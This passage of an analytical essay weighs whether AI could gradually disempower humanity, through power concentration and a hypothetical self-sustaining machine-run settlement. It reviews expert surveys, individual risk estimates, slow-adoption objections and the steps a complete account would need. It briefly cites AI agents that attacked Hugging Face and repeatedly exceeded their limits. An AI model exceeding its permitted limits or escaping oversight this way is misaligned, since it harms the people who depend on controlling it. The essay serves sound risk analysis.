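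The answers also depend on who responds. Before a public event at Harvard about AI risk, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew on. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The two findings are compatible, since someone can think a disaster has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something else.

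#### Concentrated power

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) addresses power more directly. The study surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 and let them revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. For each of 24 risks, experts in that area estimated the chance of different levels of harm by 2030.

One risk was power centralisation, which the researchers defined as AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain groups, especially those with access to powerful AI. Experts gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carried on as they were, and an 11 per cent chance with practical, cost-effective countermeasures. One expert said it would be hard to reverse the concentration through technical measures alone, because the organisations developing AI are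 often best placed to capture its benefits.

Those figures are the chance of a catastrophe, defined as harm that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. They are not the chance of permanent rule by a few people. Ten months without the settlement's electricity would cost the invented region about $100 billion, but the region could still recover. Forecasters in earlier tournaments used much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, and gave chances of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

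The survey item closest to a machine-run settlement was "self-proliferation", which was part of a broad category of dangerous AI capabilities that also included deception and weapons development. Experts gave the whole category a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, or 12 per cent with countermeasures, so these figures are weak evidence about self-copying machines in particular.

AI Impacts asked researchers how much concern various developments over the next 30 years deserved. Between 69 and 72 per cent thought that authoritarian control of populations and growing inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers may therefore worry more about how people will use AI than about machines acting against everyone.

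#### Individual estimates

Some people who work on AI safety give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent. He was interviewed for a series whose producers found people through their own contacts and acknowledge that the group is not representative.

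Paul Christiano, who in 2019 described how people might lose control gradually, now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Others dismiss such warnings, including Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, who called the arguments "sci-fi" (CityNews, *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, 2026).

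Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no past cases to count and no established theory to calculate from. That is a good reason not to treat 10 per cent as a measurement. But many of the surveyed researchers do not consider the risk negligible, and a government that ignores it is also judging how likely it is.

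### Would slow adoption leave enough time?

Some objections each weaken a single premise. Models of yearly doubling do not describe an isolated site, experiments have found no clear sign of open-ended hoarding, and standby plants can keep dependence low. Narayanan and Kapoor challenge several premises at once in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and restricted access.

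Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Invention can be fast, but adoption is limited by how quickly organisations can change. Factories took about 40 years to gain the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to reorganise buildings and work around electric motors. They expect AI adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, premise 2 is less likely, and institutions have more time to stop premises 5 and 6 from coming true.

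This is a strong argument against a sudden loss of control, especially for a settlement that needs permits and customers. It is weaker for a new automated zone, which has no old factory to reorganise. Slow adoption can also end in deep dependence, as it did with electricity, which no modern city could now give up without severe harm, though governments had decades to learn to regulate electricity companies. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count concentration of power among the AI risks that deserve attention.

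*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that aviation, medicine and nuclear power developed better safety rules over time, but argues that this shows only that institutions can adapt, not that they will adapt enough. For example, if important changes to AI systems arrived every four months and a safety review took a year, three changes would arrive before the first review ended. This would be harmless if companies had to wait for approval before using each change, so the outcome depends on the rules as well as on speed. The paper's argument is general and does not show that institutions would fail in any particular case.

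People who worry about gradual disempowerment can also accept that AI adoption will be slow. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit focused on AI's risks to society, told the Los Angeles Times that people are handing over "more and more power" to AI as it automates the economy. Slow adoption helps only if people use the extra time to keep alternatives to AI, and they may see no reason to while each new use of AI seems to work.

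### Is the argument too vague to test?

Critics can also complain that no observation would count against the idea of gradual disempowerment. If people become poorer, they seem to be losing power, but becoming richer wouldn't rule this out, because they may be losing it without noticing.

Some people who take the risks seriously acknowledge part of this problem. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn about AI, wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about how likely gradual disempowerment is, and finds it hard to separate from the danger of power-seeking AI. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, writes that people mostly describe extinction risks from AI in comparatively vague terms, without concrete steps from today's systems to a catastrophe.

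Anyone arguing that gradual disempowerment is likely has to identify the steps that would lead to it. A common defence for leaving them out is that we can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. This might apply to a very capable AI that was trying to take control, but it doesn't work for gradual disempowerment, where there may be no player trying to win.

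Some of those steps can be tested for a settlement. If a region bought 60 per cent of its electricity from a settlement for 20 years, shut the settlement down every year for inspection, and regularly refused it more land, that would be good evidence against premises 5 and 6. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests measuring smaller quantities before then, such as how often people detect a particular dangerous behaviour in time, and how often they stop it after detecting it.

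### What a complete account would have to show

Chin breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence, and maps the steps between them. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general abilities, the event is that it displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. In between, AI spreads through the economy and people lose the jobs that pay for their basic needs. Chin assigns no probabilities and presents this as one possible scenario.

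Chin uses the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a historical parallel, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American share prices. The crash shows that years of gradual automation can end in a sudden failure. But prices rebounded in less than half an hour, so the crash is poor evidence that such a failure would be permanent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a higher standard, requiring a complete account to explain what starts the process, how it spreads, why the safeguards fail, what permanent outcome follows and why people could not recover. Evidence for one step is not necessarily evidence for the next. The table applies this standard to a machine-run settlement.

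| Step | What the account must explain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Who builds a self-sustaining settlement, and how it makes or replaces its chips | A working example, even a small one |
| Spread | Why it outgrows people's ability to respond and keeps passing its limits | Growth measured at a real site, and agents observed over years |
| Failed safeguards | Why owners, suppliers and regulators all fail to stop it | Tests of how often these safeguards fail together |
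| Permanent outcome | Why people could never replace what it supplies or regain authority over it | Any case in which machines caused such a loss |

The links between the premises have less support than some of the premises, because the evidence comes from very different systems. Binder's automated economy grows quickly, but only in a model. The East India Company gained influence over governments, but it relied on people to do its work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face repeatedly exceeded their limits and come closest to combining two premises, but they could not support themselves, and no government depended on them. None of these cases shows how likely a settlement would be to gain influence if it already sustained itself and kept growing without permission.

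Permanence is the least certain step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that failing to recover by a certain date does not show that recovery is impossible. A dependent region could still build other power stations later, so its loss would be permanent only if something kept preventing that.
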